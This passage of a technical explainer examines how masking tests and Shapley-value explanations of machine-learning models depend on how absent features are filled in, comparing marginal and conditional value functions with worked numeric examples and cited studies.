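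Suppose an image has five red pixels and four blue ones, and the random connections add one to the blue count for each black pixel. Painting a background pixel black raises the blue count to five, equal to the red count. The probability of "red" falls, even though the background doesn't affect the network's output in normal images. Painting a blue pixel black has no effect, because the blue count loses one for the missing blue pixel and gains one for the new black pixel.

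### How far the test rankings depart from the known one

The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking of eight attribution methods and the ranking based on the known answer. Sensitivity-N masks random sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in the model's output tracks the sum of the masked pixels' attribution scores.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
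| Reacts to unfamiliar colors | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colors | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three tests agreed less with the known answer when the network reacted to unfamiliar colors, and insertion's results became almost unrelated to it. Insertion starts from a black image, so the network's input contains the most unfamiliar pixels during the steps that shape the curve.

The size of these differences is unreliable. In the paper's appendix, the known ranking for the first network uses only the pixels that support the winning color, while the one for the second uses all the patch pixels. The appendix also lists the same deletion order for both networks, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.61 can't come from a change in how deletion ranked the methods. The listed ranks also don't reproduce the published correlations. For insertion, they give −0.36 with the reaction and 0.76 without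 it, a gap in the same direction as the published one but much larger.

In a simpler setting, where a network counts white pixels on a black background, the three correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. Black was the true background there, but Zhang and colleagues had also adapted the tests to that network. The adapted tests in effect counted the white pixels masked so far, so much of the agreement came from the adaptation.

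On the hand-built network, the choice of filler also affected how accurate the attribution methods themselves were. Integrated gradients and occlusion both met a minimum standard of agreement with the known answer when their reference was the true background color, but not when it was black.

### DiFull: regions that cannot affect the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses a trained network and controls which parts of the image reach each output. In its DiFull setting, four photographs form a two-by-two grid. The network processes each photograph separately, and each has its own final classification step. The score for the top left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, so any attribution of that score to them is wrong.

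An attribution method's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class so that the test can catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. Grad-CAM, applied to the last layer as usual, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE did poorly because its random masks often hide parts of several photographs at once, so it also gave attribution to the disconnected parts.

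RISE had the best areas under the deletion and insertion curves in the paper that introduced it, so its poor result here is a reason to doubt that those areas closely track faithfulness. The two results are only roughly comparable, though, because Rao and colleagues used different networks and only 1,000 random masks instead of several thousand.

DiFull can detect attribution to the wrong photograph but can't judge the ranking of pixels within the right one, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A method that scattered random scores over the correct photograph would get a perfect score. The separation between photographs is also artificial, so they tried a milder version, DiPart, in which neighboring photographs can influence each other near their borders, and got very similar results. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also reports similar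 results on CIFAR-10.

### Editing text so that it stays natural

Nobody knows the correct ranking for an ordinary language model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* instead tries to remove the source of error by keeping every altered text natural. It covers autoregressive models, which predict the next word and, unlike BERT, have not learned to handle mask tokens.

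The test needs a second language model to edit texts. Each training example for this model contains a text with 5 to 50 percent of its words masked, followed by the text's label and the original text, so the model learns to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label.

1. Use the attribution method to find the words that most favor the predicted label over the runner-up.
2. Mask the top 10 percent of them, and ask the editor to fill the gaps to fit the runner-up label.
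3. If the prediction doesn't change, mask another 10 percent and try again, up to 50 percent.

The fewer words the editor has to replace, the better the attribution.

To check whether the edited texts are natural, the paper measures how probable they are under the tested model. It flags a text as out-of-distribution if it is less probable than 99 percent of the original texts. The table shows the share of edited film reviews that were flagged, as a range over six attribution methods, for two versions of the small language model Gemma. One was trained further on the reviews, and the other was a general instruction-following version.

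| Replacement | Trained on the reviews | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (three models) | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |
| Deleting the words | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |

The editors kept most texts natural for both versions of Gemma. The mask token and the attention mask, which Hase and colleagues recommend for BERT, did badly with the general version.

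The low figures for the fine-tuned version have two possible explanations. The paper suggests that fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to damaged text. But fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at recognizing normal text, in which case the check would miss strange inputs. The rankings favor the first explanation, because with the fine-tuned model the attribution methods ranked similarly under all the replacements, while with the general version the rankings agreed well only across the three editors.

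When one editor chose words in film reviews by the size of the gradient, it had to mask 33.5 percent of them on average to change the fine-tuned model's prediction. It had to mask 44.6 percent when choosing words at random and 45.7 percent when using integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues also tested film reviews, but found integrated gradients well ahead of the gradient. The models and tests differ, and here integrated gradients averaged only five points along its path, so each result could be right for its own model. For the general version, no method consistently beat random selection on news articles.

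Agreement between editors doesn't show that they rank the methods correctly, since all three learned the same task from the same kind of examples. The paper also warns that an editor might exploit the tested model's shortcuts to change the label. Natural text doesn't remove every source of error either. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that tests can penalize a method because masking by its scores removes more information than masking by another method's, and it corrects for the expected loss.

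### Does a restored output mean restored computation?

In an insertion test, a partly restored image may produce the original prediction through a different pathway in the network than the full image does. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they created EQO, a method that searches directly for a high insertion score. EQO finds masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the image, with each smaller mask inside the next larger one, and averages them into an attribution map.

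Their main check asks whether the insertion score depends on the internal features behind the original prediction:

1. Run the network on the intact image, and switch off the internal channel whose loss most lowers the probability of the predicted class.
2. Keep switching off channels in this way until the probability has halved.
3. Run the insertion test with those channels off, and compare the result with the normal score.

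ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with all channels on

If ρ is 0.4, only 40 percent of the score remains. A value near 1 means that the score on the masked images hardly depended on the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score on VGG16, so the choice of channels matters.

A second check uses a completely black image, which contains no evidence for any object. The attribution method tries to find a mask that makes the network predict a requested class. A sound method should fail, so the correct outcome is known for an ordinary trained network. The table shows the results for ResNet50.

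| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | ρ | Success on black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | not tested |

EQO had by far the best insertion score, but most of that score remained after the important channels were removed. EQO could also make the network classify a black image as almost any class, because blending black with the filler through a mask can create a pattern the network recognizes. The filter blocks any step in the search that would move an internal value further from its value on the intact image. Using it eliminated both problems and most of EQO's lead.

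This matters for methods that optimize masking scores. Møller and colleagues train such a method and also check that its attributions change when noise distorts the network's weights. That check wouldn't reveal rerouting, because a map that exploits the network's quirks also depends on those weights.

The checks also have weaknesses. Switching off a channel by setting it to zero is itself a masking test inside the network, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that it may create unnatural internal states. Replacing channels with their average values sometimes gave a ρ above 1. The two checks can also disagree. On VGG16, one version of the filter had a ρ of 0.424, close to those of existing methods, but succeeded on 95.2 percent of the black-image trials. On a vision transformer, a version of ρ for image patches was 0.453 for EQO and slightly higher for two established methods.

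A different route is also not always an error. If half of a sheep is hidden, the network may have to rely more on the visible half. The black image is stronger evidence because it contains nothing to rely on.

### Do results from built models carry over?

The main objection to known-answer tests is that built models may differ from trained ones in the ways that matter. Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly their network responds to black, and an ordinary network may respond much less strongly. They concede that their model does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not study transformers. *Tracr* (2023) describes how to build transformers by compiling readable programs into their weights, but says this method will probably never produce a full language model.

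Zhang and colleagues reply that a method which fails in a simple, controlled setting is unreliable in a more complex one. Their argument is sound for general claims, because a single failure refutes the claim that a test works for every model of a certain kind. Passing on one model proves much less, because the test may still fail on the next. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked tests of language models' explanations on four tasks and found that how well the tests worked varied with both the task and the model.

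But the reply doesn't refute narrower claims. A tester might claim only that deletion works for classifiers that have learned to ignore gray patches, which excludes a network built to react erratically to unfamiliar colors. Because deletion failed on the built network, the tester has to support the narrower claim with evidence from the model in question, for example by covering irrelevant regions and checking that the output stays the same.

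## Why Shapley-style explanations have the same problem

Shapley-style explanations remove features to compute their scores, so the model's response to missing features affects them before anyone runs a masking test.

### How the Shapley value divides credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Any subset of the players is a coalition, and a value function v gives the amount v(S) that the coalition S would earn without the other players. The Shapley value of player i is

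φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not include i,

where d is the number of players and |S| is the number in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

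*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the example of three men who earn one dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they earn $5. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after him, which averages $3. The second man adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after him, which averages $2. The third man always adds nothing.

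Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

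Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. It uses games in which a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of a group T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Any value function that gives the empty coalition zero is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines all the scores. The question game, for example, is 5 times the game for the first man alone, plus 4 times the game for the second man alone, minus 4 times the game for the two together. The first man gets 5 − 4/2 = 3 and the second gets 4 − 4/2 = 2, as before.

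### What the axioms leave open

To explain a model's prediction, we treat the features as players. The value of the full coalition is the model's output f(x), and the features' Shapley values sum to the difference between that output and the value of the empty coalition.

In the question game, we know the team would earn $4 without the first man. But most models have no output for an input without its first feature, so someone has to choose a rule for v(S). The axioms do not help with this choice, because the proof takes v as given and does not involve the model.

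Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the Shapley axioms apply to the value function v, not the model f. The null player axiom, for instance, gives zero attribution to a feature that never changes v. But a feature that the model ignores may still change v, depending on how v is defined. They list several published definitions and argue that the results differ enough to make the uniqueness proof "meaningless".

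An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much depends on the definition. The model is f = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and absent features take their values from a fixed reference input. If the reference is (0, 0), neither feature adds anything without the other, so each gets ½. If the reference is (1, 0), x₁ already has the value 1 when it is absent, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms. The reference input supplies the replacement values, so computing the explanation requires the same choice as running a masking test.

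Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the winnings in the question game, and their answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with other methods. This supports the way Shapley values divide credit, but not any particular rule for missing features, because the participants knew how many questions each man had answered and did not need such a rule.

### The marginal value function

The usual rule keeps the present features as they are and fills in the absent ones from other data points:

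v(S) = E[f(features in S from x, other features from X)],

where X is a random row of the data, drawn without regard to the features in S. This is the marginal value function. To estimate it for one coalition, a program does the following:

1. Copy the features in S from the input x.
2. Draw another row from the data and copy the remaining features from it.
3. Run the model on the combined row.
4. Repeat with other rows and average the outputs.

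Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-style methods. They originally defined v with replacements that fit the present features, and used the marginal rule as an approximation that assumes independent features. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that this approximation dominates recent work and that the most widely used software relies on it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the marginal rule is also the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees.

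In the SHAP software library, KernelSHAP replaces absent features with values from a "background dataset" that the user supplies. This can be the whole training set, but for larger problems the documentation suggests a single reference row or a summary of the data. If the background is a single row of zeros, absent features are set to zero, as in the simplest deletion test.

Real features are usually related, so a combination of two rows can be less plausible than either row. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Two of its features were marital status and relationship, which describes the person's role in the household. To explain the prediction for someone who has never married, the calculation can keep "never married" and draw "husband" from another person's row, so the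 network makes a prediction for a husband who has never married.

The score for marital status averages differences between a coalition that includes marital status and the same coalition without it, and such combinations can affect every one of these differences. If relationship is absent from both coalitions, the first includes marital status but not relationship. If relationship is present in both, the second includes relationship but not marital status. Either way, one coalition's value comes from rows that may combine one person's marital status with another person's relationship.

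The marginal values indicated that the network depended more on marital status than on relationship. But the two features are closely correlated, so the data give little basis for choosing between them. The difference may reflect how the network happened to divide its weight between them, and the calculation measures that division partly on made-up people with impossible combinations of the two features.

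### Over a million coalitions, one certain to be real

Each feature is either present or absent, so d features give 2^d coalitions, or 1,048,576 for 20 features. Only the full coalition is sure to be a real input, since it is the input being explained.

The empty coalition also uses a real input if all the features come from the same background row, but it may not if the background is a row of zeros or an average. The other 1,048,574 coalitions combine features from the input with features from the background. Some of these combinations will be plausible, but the procedure doesn't check which.

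With two or more features, every difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in the Shapley formula includes at least one of these mixed coalitions. The formula never compares the full coalition directly with the empty one, because they differ by more than one feature.

Evaluating every coalition is generally impractical above about 20 features, so programs often use a sample. For d features, KernelSHAP runs 2d + 2,048 evaluations per prediction by default, or 2,088 for 20 features. Sampling saves time but still estimates the same average over the same kinds of inputs. TreeSHAP can compute the marginal Shapley values exactly for decision trees, which removes the sampling error, but the values still depend on unrealistic rows.

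A simpler variant draws each absent feature from a different row, so the absent features may conflict with one another as well as with the present ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, found that analysts nevertheless rated this variant the clearest. The study suggests that the variant's logic may be easier to follow than that of more complex distributions. Their ratings are little evidence of whether the scores are faithful.

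### Gray patches and mask tokens

Filling in an image's absent pixels from another image produces unrealistic images. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows examples in which some pixels of a handwritten digit are kept and the rest come from other digits, leaving jumbles of strokes that nobody would write.

Programs for images therefore often use a simpler filler. The image version of SHAP replaces absent regions with a fixed value, such as gray, or fills them by blurring or inpainting. The text version replaces absent words with the model's mask token, or with "…" if the model has none. This version uses only one replacement per coalition, so it doesn't average over possible contents. If the features are the four words of "The acting was superb", 15 of the 16 coalitions contain at least one mask.

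Shapley-style explanations replace absent features with the same fillers that testers use, with the same drawbacks. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as "dog". If absent pixels become black, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

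Suppose the photograph has just two patches, a dog and some grass. The table gives invented probabilities of "dog" for two classifiers that agree on the intact photograph.

| Visible patches | Ordinary classifier | Classifier that associates black with dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and grass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grass only | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For the ordinary classifier, the dog patch contributes 0.80 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.80. For the other classifier, it contributes 0.10 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is only 0.15. The dog looks unimportant because the black filler supplies much of the same evidence.

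### Models A and B get different explanations

Model A computes x₁ and model B computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, and both fit the data perfectly because the two features are always equal. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally common, and we want to explain the output for (1, 1). The table shows every input that the marginal calculation uses.

| Present features | Inputs to the model | Model A's outputs | Value for A | Model B's outputs | Value for B |
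|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 5 | 3 |
| x₂ | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 and −5 | −2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature can be added first or second. In model A, adding x₁ changes the output by 1 in either order and adding x₂ changes it by 0, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). In model B, adding x₁ changes the output by 3 − 0 = 3 if it is first and 1 − (−2) = 3 if it is second. Adding x₂ changes it by −2 − 0 = −2 if it is first and 1 − 3 = −2 if it is second, so the Shapley values are (3, −2). Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models with independent features, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), gives the same numbers.

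The two explanations differ although the models agree on every real input. The whole difference comes from the impossible inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which combine features from different data points. For any model that fits these data, linear or not, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ + [f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1)] / 4

φ₂ = ½ − [f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1)] / 4.

The data determine only that the two scores add up to 1. The split depends on the model's outputs for the two impossible inputs, which training did not constrain. For model A the bracket is 1 − (−1) = 2, and for model B it is 5 − (−5) = 10. A model that averages the two features outputs 0 for both impossible inputs, so each feature gets ½. The starting weights determined which of these models gradient descent produced, so they also determine the explanation.

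Model B does multiply x₂ by −2, so its scores correctly describe its formula. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that the marginal rule has a principled interpretation of this kind, as a description of how the prediction function responds when someone sets its inputs. However, the scores do not show what B learned from the data.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can match the true function everywhere in the data and still have very different Shapley values from it. Such a model has no test error, so checking accuracy will not reveal the difference. In general, changing a model only on inputs outside the data can change its explanations without changing its predictions on real inputs.

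### When combining rows creates outliers

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested how often marginal Shapley values are wrong, using data for which the expected answer is known. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1 percent that were outliers, the first five features were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly.

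An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if the first five features had the five highest Shapley values. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the features had the least noise, and about two thirds when they had the most. Explanations from Shapley values that keep the replacements close to the data were wrong far less often.

The marginal calculation also creates new outliers. If it takes some features from a point near 1 and the others from a point near 0, the combined row breaks the pattern in the data even when it includes none of the five unusual values. The detector may be right to label this row an outlier. Frye and colleagues call evaluating a model outside the region where it was trained a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem", but here the scores can mislead even if the model's output for the combined row is sensible.

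As in other tests with designed data, the expected answer does not show which features the forest used. But the forest's outputs for the combined rows were distributed very differently from its outputs for real data, which supports the explanation that the combinations caused the errors.

### Why a deletion test approves the scores

A deletion test will not detect the problem in models A and B if it replaces removed features in the same way, for example by filling in values from random data points and averaging the outputs.

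| Features replaced | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | −2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion area, x₁ first | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Deletion area, x₂ first | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The outputs are the same coalition values as before, since replacing x₁ leaves only x₂ present. For both models, the ranking that puts x₁ first does better on the test, and the Shapley values give the same ranking. Replacing x₁ lowers model B's output by 3 and replacing x₂ raises it by 2, which matches the scores (3, −2). The outputs also match those from the earlier test with zeros, because both models are linear and both features average zero.

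Swapping B's weights gives the model −2x₁ + 3x₂, which still fits the data. Its Shapley values are (−2, 3), and the deletion test now scores the ranking with x₂ first higher. Two models with identical predictions on the data can therefore get opposite rankings, and both pass the test. The explanation and the test use the same outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their agreement isn't evidence that the data support either ranking.

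For some tests, this agreement is a mathematical result. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a score called infidelity, where lower is better. In the version that removes features, the tester replaces random sets of features and calculates

infidelity = average of (sum of the replaced features' scores − actual drop in output)².

"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" proves that Shapley values minimize infidelity when the test uses the same replacement value as they do and chooses the sets of features to replace with KernelSHAP's weights. For model B, the scores (3, −2) predict every drop exactly, so their infidelity is zero. Equal scores of ½ would be off by 2.5 whenever the tester replaced a single feature. They would therefore have higher infidelity, although nothing in the data favors one feature over the other.

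This result matters for experiments that use masking to show that Shapley values are faithful. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) replaced random sets of features with baseline values and measured the correlation between the model's outputs and the attributions of the replaced features. Shapley values scored best on the smaller datasets. The test differs from infidelity, but it also gives higher scores to attributions that predict the effect of replacing sets of features. If the Shapley values were computed with baselines similar to the test's, part of their lead came from the design of the test.

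Lundberg and Lee's original evidence for SHAP also included a masking test. They used each attribution method to choose 20 percent of the pixels in an image of a handwritten 8, then masked those pixels to make a classifier predict 3. Over 20 images, methods that approximated Shapley values more closely changed the prediction more. This shows that the scores predicted the effect of masking, which is close to what they are designed to do.

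The overlap does not explain all of their success, since Shapley values also did well in Blücher and colleagues' main comparison when the test used a different filler. But both fillers may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

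## Keeping Shapley values close to the data, and what it costs

The marginal rule produces impossible inputs because it draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. The conditional value function draws them to fit:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X has the same values as x for the features in S].

The conditional value is the model's average output over all inputs that match x on the present features, the same quantity that inpainting tests estimate for images. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional and marginal rules agree only when the features are independent. Many papers call conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold" and marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold". The manifold is the region that realistic data occupy.

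### Models A and B get the same explanation

The conditional rule explains the output for (1, 1) by running models A (x₁) and B (3x₁ − 2x₂) only on the two real data points.

| Present features | Inputs that match | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In both models, a feature adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so the Shapley values are (½, ½). Every other model that fits the data gets the same scores, so the starting weights no longer matter. But x₂ now gets half the credit in model A, which doesn't use it.

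An unused feature can even get more credit than the one the model uses. In the earlier inpainting example with a correlation of 0.9, model A outputs 0.8 for the input (0.8, 1), and its expected output given only x₂ is 0.9. So x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0.45. Feature x₁ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.35.

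### Two views of what an explanation should use

Frye and colleagues defend conditional values with an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Training settles a model's outputs only on inputs like the training data.
2. An explanation should not depend on outputs that training left unsettled.
3. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs should therefore get the same explanation.

They add that marginal values can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of people and was just as accurate. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the two networks had similar conditional values.

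The marginal score correctly showed that the new network no longer responded to the recorded sex. But other features, such as being a husband, reveal a person's sex, and the network's decisions had hardly changed, which would matter to someone checking for discrimination.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, also favor the conditional rule. They note that the conditional expectation minimizes the squared error when predicting the model's output from the present features. They treat marginal values as an approximation that can be badly wrong when features are related. However, their simulations measure each method's distance from the exact conditional values, so the simulations can't show that conditional values are the right target.

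Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from a different question.

1. An explanation should describe how the output depends on the model's inputs.
2. This is a causal question about the function: what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value?
3. Setting one input leaves the other inputs alone, so the absent features should keep their usual distribution.

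Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real feature, such as a person's age, from the number that a program feeds into the model. Age and income may be linked in the world, but a program can change one number without changing the other. Learning someone's age also changes what we expect their income to be, so a conditional value mixes the effects of the two. They conclude that the marginal rule is correct in its own right, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional values better are misguided.

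This causal claim is only about how the model's inputs affect its output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also considers causal relations among the features. Its values match marginal Shapley values when a hidden common cause links the features, and conditional ones when the features influence each other in a cycle.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional Shapley values break axioms when those axioms are applied to the model instead of the value function. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of its ten features. The conditional method also gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

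Another of their examples is the model f = 100x + y, with three equally common data points: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet the conditional score of y is about 16 for (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y gets credit for the information it carries about x.

Their argument that the conditional rule also breaks linearity is weaker. In their example, y's score for the sum of two functions differs from the sum of its scores for each function. But they explain each function using only the feature it contains, and explain the sum using both. If all three calculations include both features, the scores add up correctly (11.25 + 2 = 13.25). The example instead shows that a conditional score depends on which other features are included.

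Models A and B show that no method can satisfy both sides. Suppose a method must give the same scores to models that agree on all the data, give zero to features a model ignores, and make the scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for (1, 1) and the average output. Model A ignores x₂, so x₂ must get zero. A model that computes x₂ gives the same outputs on the data but ignores x₁, so x₁ must get zero too. The scores then add up to 0 instead of 1.

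### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and they tested their argument with one case of each kind.

In the first case, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced as many as ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

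This result was nearly certain in advance. In a linear model, the marginal score wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ) is exactly the change the test produces when it sets feature i to its average. For logistic regression, this holds for the log odds, which they measured. The test also changes numbers in a table, whereas a real applicant who changes one feature may change others with it, and can't change some at all. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference person who has the same unchangeable features, such as age, so that those features get no credit.

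In the second case, from biology, a researcher wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because the conditional rule also gives credit to relevant genes that the model dropped. But it gives credit to irrelevant genes that correlate with relevant ones too, so a high-scoring gene is worth testing but may not affect the response.

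Changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. With Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, the marginal Shapley values also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and the conditional rule still assigned credit to the index because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist size. They suggest that this could reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that the same score would lead people to believe the model uses the feature directly. Both are right, because a conditional score can't distinguish direct use of a feature from use through a stand-in.

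Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional values describe the data. If a model predicts the true probability of each label y, the conditional value of a coalition is p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the present features. They tested this with a random forest that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a new forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These Shapley values agreed with the conditional values of the original forest, so in this test the conditional rule measured roughly what retraining measures.

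The distinction drawn by Chen and colleagues settles much of the dispute, since the two rules answer different questions, but it is less helpful for complex models. Their experiments use only linear models, which follow the same simple formula on unrealistic inputs as on real ones. For a neural network, an explanation that is true to the model also reflects erratic outputs for people who could not exist, which is of little use to a loan applicant.

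### Estimating conditional values

The conditional rule requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for every coalition. The obvious estimate is the model's average output over the training rows that match x on the present features. But with continuous features, often no other row matches exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in x is unique, whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score regardless of the model.

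Aas and colleagues tried several ways around this:

- **A normal distribution:** they fit one to the data and use its formula for the absent features.
- **A copula:** this models how features vary together separately from how each one varies on its own, so the individual features need not be normal.
- **Nearby rows:** they weight each training row by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from x on the present features and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

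With a very large σ, the last method weights all rows equally and becomes the marginal rule. The method worked well with up to about three present features, but the other two did better with more, because few rows are close to x on many features at once. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a similar method that draws the absent features from the nearest training rows.

Frye and colleagues developed two methods for more complex data. One trains a generative model to produce complete rows from the present features, runs the explained model on them, and averages the outputs. The other trains a second network g, called a surrogate, to predict the explained model's output from masked inputs by minimizing

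average of [f(x) − g(x_S)]².

The best g for this objective outputs the conditional value, so there is no need to generate rows. The table shows the average squared gap between f(x) and each method's estimate of v(S). This average can't reach zero, because the present features don't fully determine the output.

| Data | Marginal rule | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
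| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

On the drug data, the exact conditional values score 0.0436, and the surrogate came very close to that. The surrogate also needed only about a tenth as many runs of the explained model. The comparison favors the surrogate somewhat, because its training minimizes the same error that the table reports.

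Yeh and colleagues found faults in both methods. The generative model rebuilds the whole row, so the features that should stay fixed may change. A surrogate that fits its training data perfectly reproduces the average over exactly matching rows, which can give every feature the same score. Limits on the surrogate's flexibility can prevent this, but then the scores depend partly on those limits.

### Tabular foundation models

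Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, replace the surrogate with TabPFN, a network that its developers pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new rows together and predicts the missing column without any further training. Olsen and Christensen give it the explained model's outputs as the column to predict, and compare three designs:

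1. **Separate:** run TabPFN once for each coalition, with only the present features as columns.
2. **Direct:** supply the complete table, and mark the absent features as missing in the new rows.
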